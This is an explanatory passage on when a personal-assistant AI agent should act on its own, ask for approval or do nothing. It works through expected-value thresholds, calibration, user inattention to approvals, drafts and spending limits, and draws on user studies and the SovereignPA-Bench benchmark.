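| Turn on a light | 1 | p below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | p above 0.9 |
| Accept a meeting | 4 | p below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.975 | p above 0.975 |
| Send an email that cannot be recalled | 20 | p below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.995 | p above 0.995 |

An agent that is 97% sure should turn on the light without asking, but it should ask before sending the email, even if both habits are equally regular, because a wrong email does more harm. If a correct email is worth 1 and a wrong one −20, sending without asking is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 20, or 0.37, while asking first is worth 0.87.

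People seem to mind an unauthorized action more than an unnecessary request for permission. Oh and colleagues asked participants to choose between an agent that did complete work but misjudged whether to ask, and one that judged this correctly but left something out. When the user had required approval, 68% preferred the incomplete work from the agent that asked. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, only 15% preferred the incomplete work from the agent that did so, and the rest chose the complete work despite the unnecessary question.

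Frequent questions can still bother users. ProAgent's participants disliked assistants that kept asking whether they needed help, and preferred to be given information directly, such as the bus time. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on jobs such as booking flights and ordering laptops, notes that an agent that asks before each step can succeed at every task, but interrupts the user several times per task.

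### How sure an agent can be

The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated, meaning that when the agent is 99.5% sure, it is right 995 times in 1,000. Suppose an agent reports 99.5% but is right only 97% of the time. It will send the email without asking and calculate an expected value of about 0.9, when the true expected value is 0.37.

One person's habits rarely provide enough data to justify such confidence. An agent needs 29 correct predictions in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 10% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a light that someone uses every evening, that takes about a month. The agent needs 598 in a row to show that it is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. For an email that someone sends every week, that would take more than eleven years, and the habit would have to stay the same throughout.

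An agent could reach a high estimate sooner by drawing on other people's behavior or on what it can read about the situation, but someone would have to check those estimates too. Counting uncorrected emails as successes would not solve the problem, because the agent could misread silence, as it did with the newsletters. For actions that are rare and harmful to get wrong, an inferred habit can help an agent decide what to propose but will seldom justify acting without asking.

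The rule also assumes that people read what they approve. Suppose they catch only half of the unwanted emails that an agent shows them. Asking then leaves half of the mistakes in place:

ask = p × b − 0.5 × (1 − p) × c − q

With the same numbers, asking about an email is better than doing nothing only when *p* is above about 0.92, instead of 0.1. If users approve things as carelessly as Liz accepted her ThermoCoach schedule, the agent should much more often do nothing instead of asking. Each unnecessary question probably makes users more careless, since people who have approved twenty sensible requests are less likely to read the next one.

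### Making mistakes cheaper

Designers can reduce the harm a mistake does as well as improve the prediction. When LookOut was most confident, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An email agent can do the same by writing a draft. A wrong draft takes a few seconds to delete, so under the rule an agent could prepare one at 90% confidence but would need 99.5% to send the message.

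Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues liked this arrangement when the timing was right. They accepted only 27% of offers of correct help that competed with what they were doing, but 98% of offers to prepare something overnight for them to review in the morning, even when it would need correcting. On average, they were willing to spend 20 minutes on the corrections.

A spending limit is a cruder safeguard. The agents in *SovereignPA-Bench* must get approval for purchases above a set price, a rule that is easy for users to understand and for software to enforce. But price is only a rough guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Mistakenly booking an expensive flight with free cancellation may do less harm than sending a one-line reply to the wrong person.

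Being able to undo a mistaken action reduces the harm only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose a mistaken order does 1 unit of harm if it is canceled, the same as a wrongly lit lamp, and 20 if it is kept. If the user notices nine mistakes out of ten before the deadline, the average harm is 2.9, and the agent needs to be about 97% sure before ordering. If the user notices only one in ten, the average harm is 18.1 and the threshold goes back above 99%, even though the shop's cancellation policy is the same.
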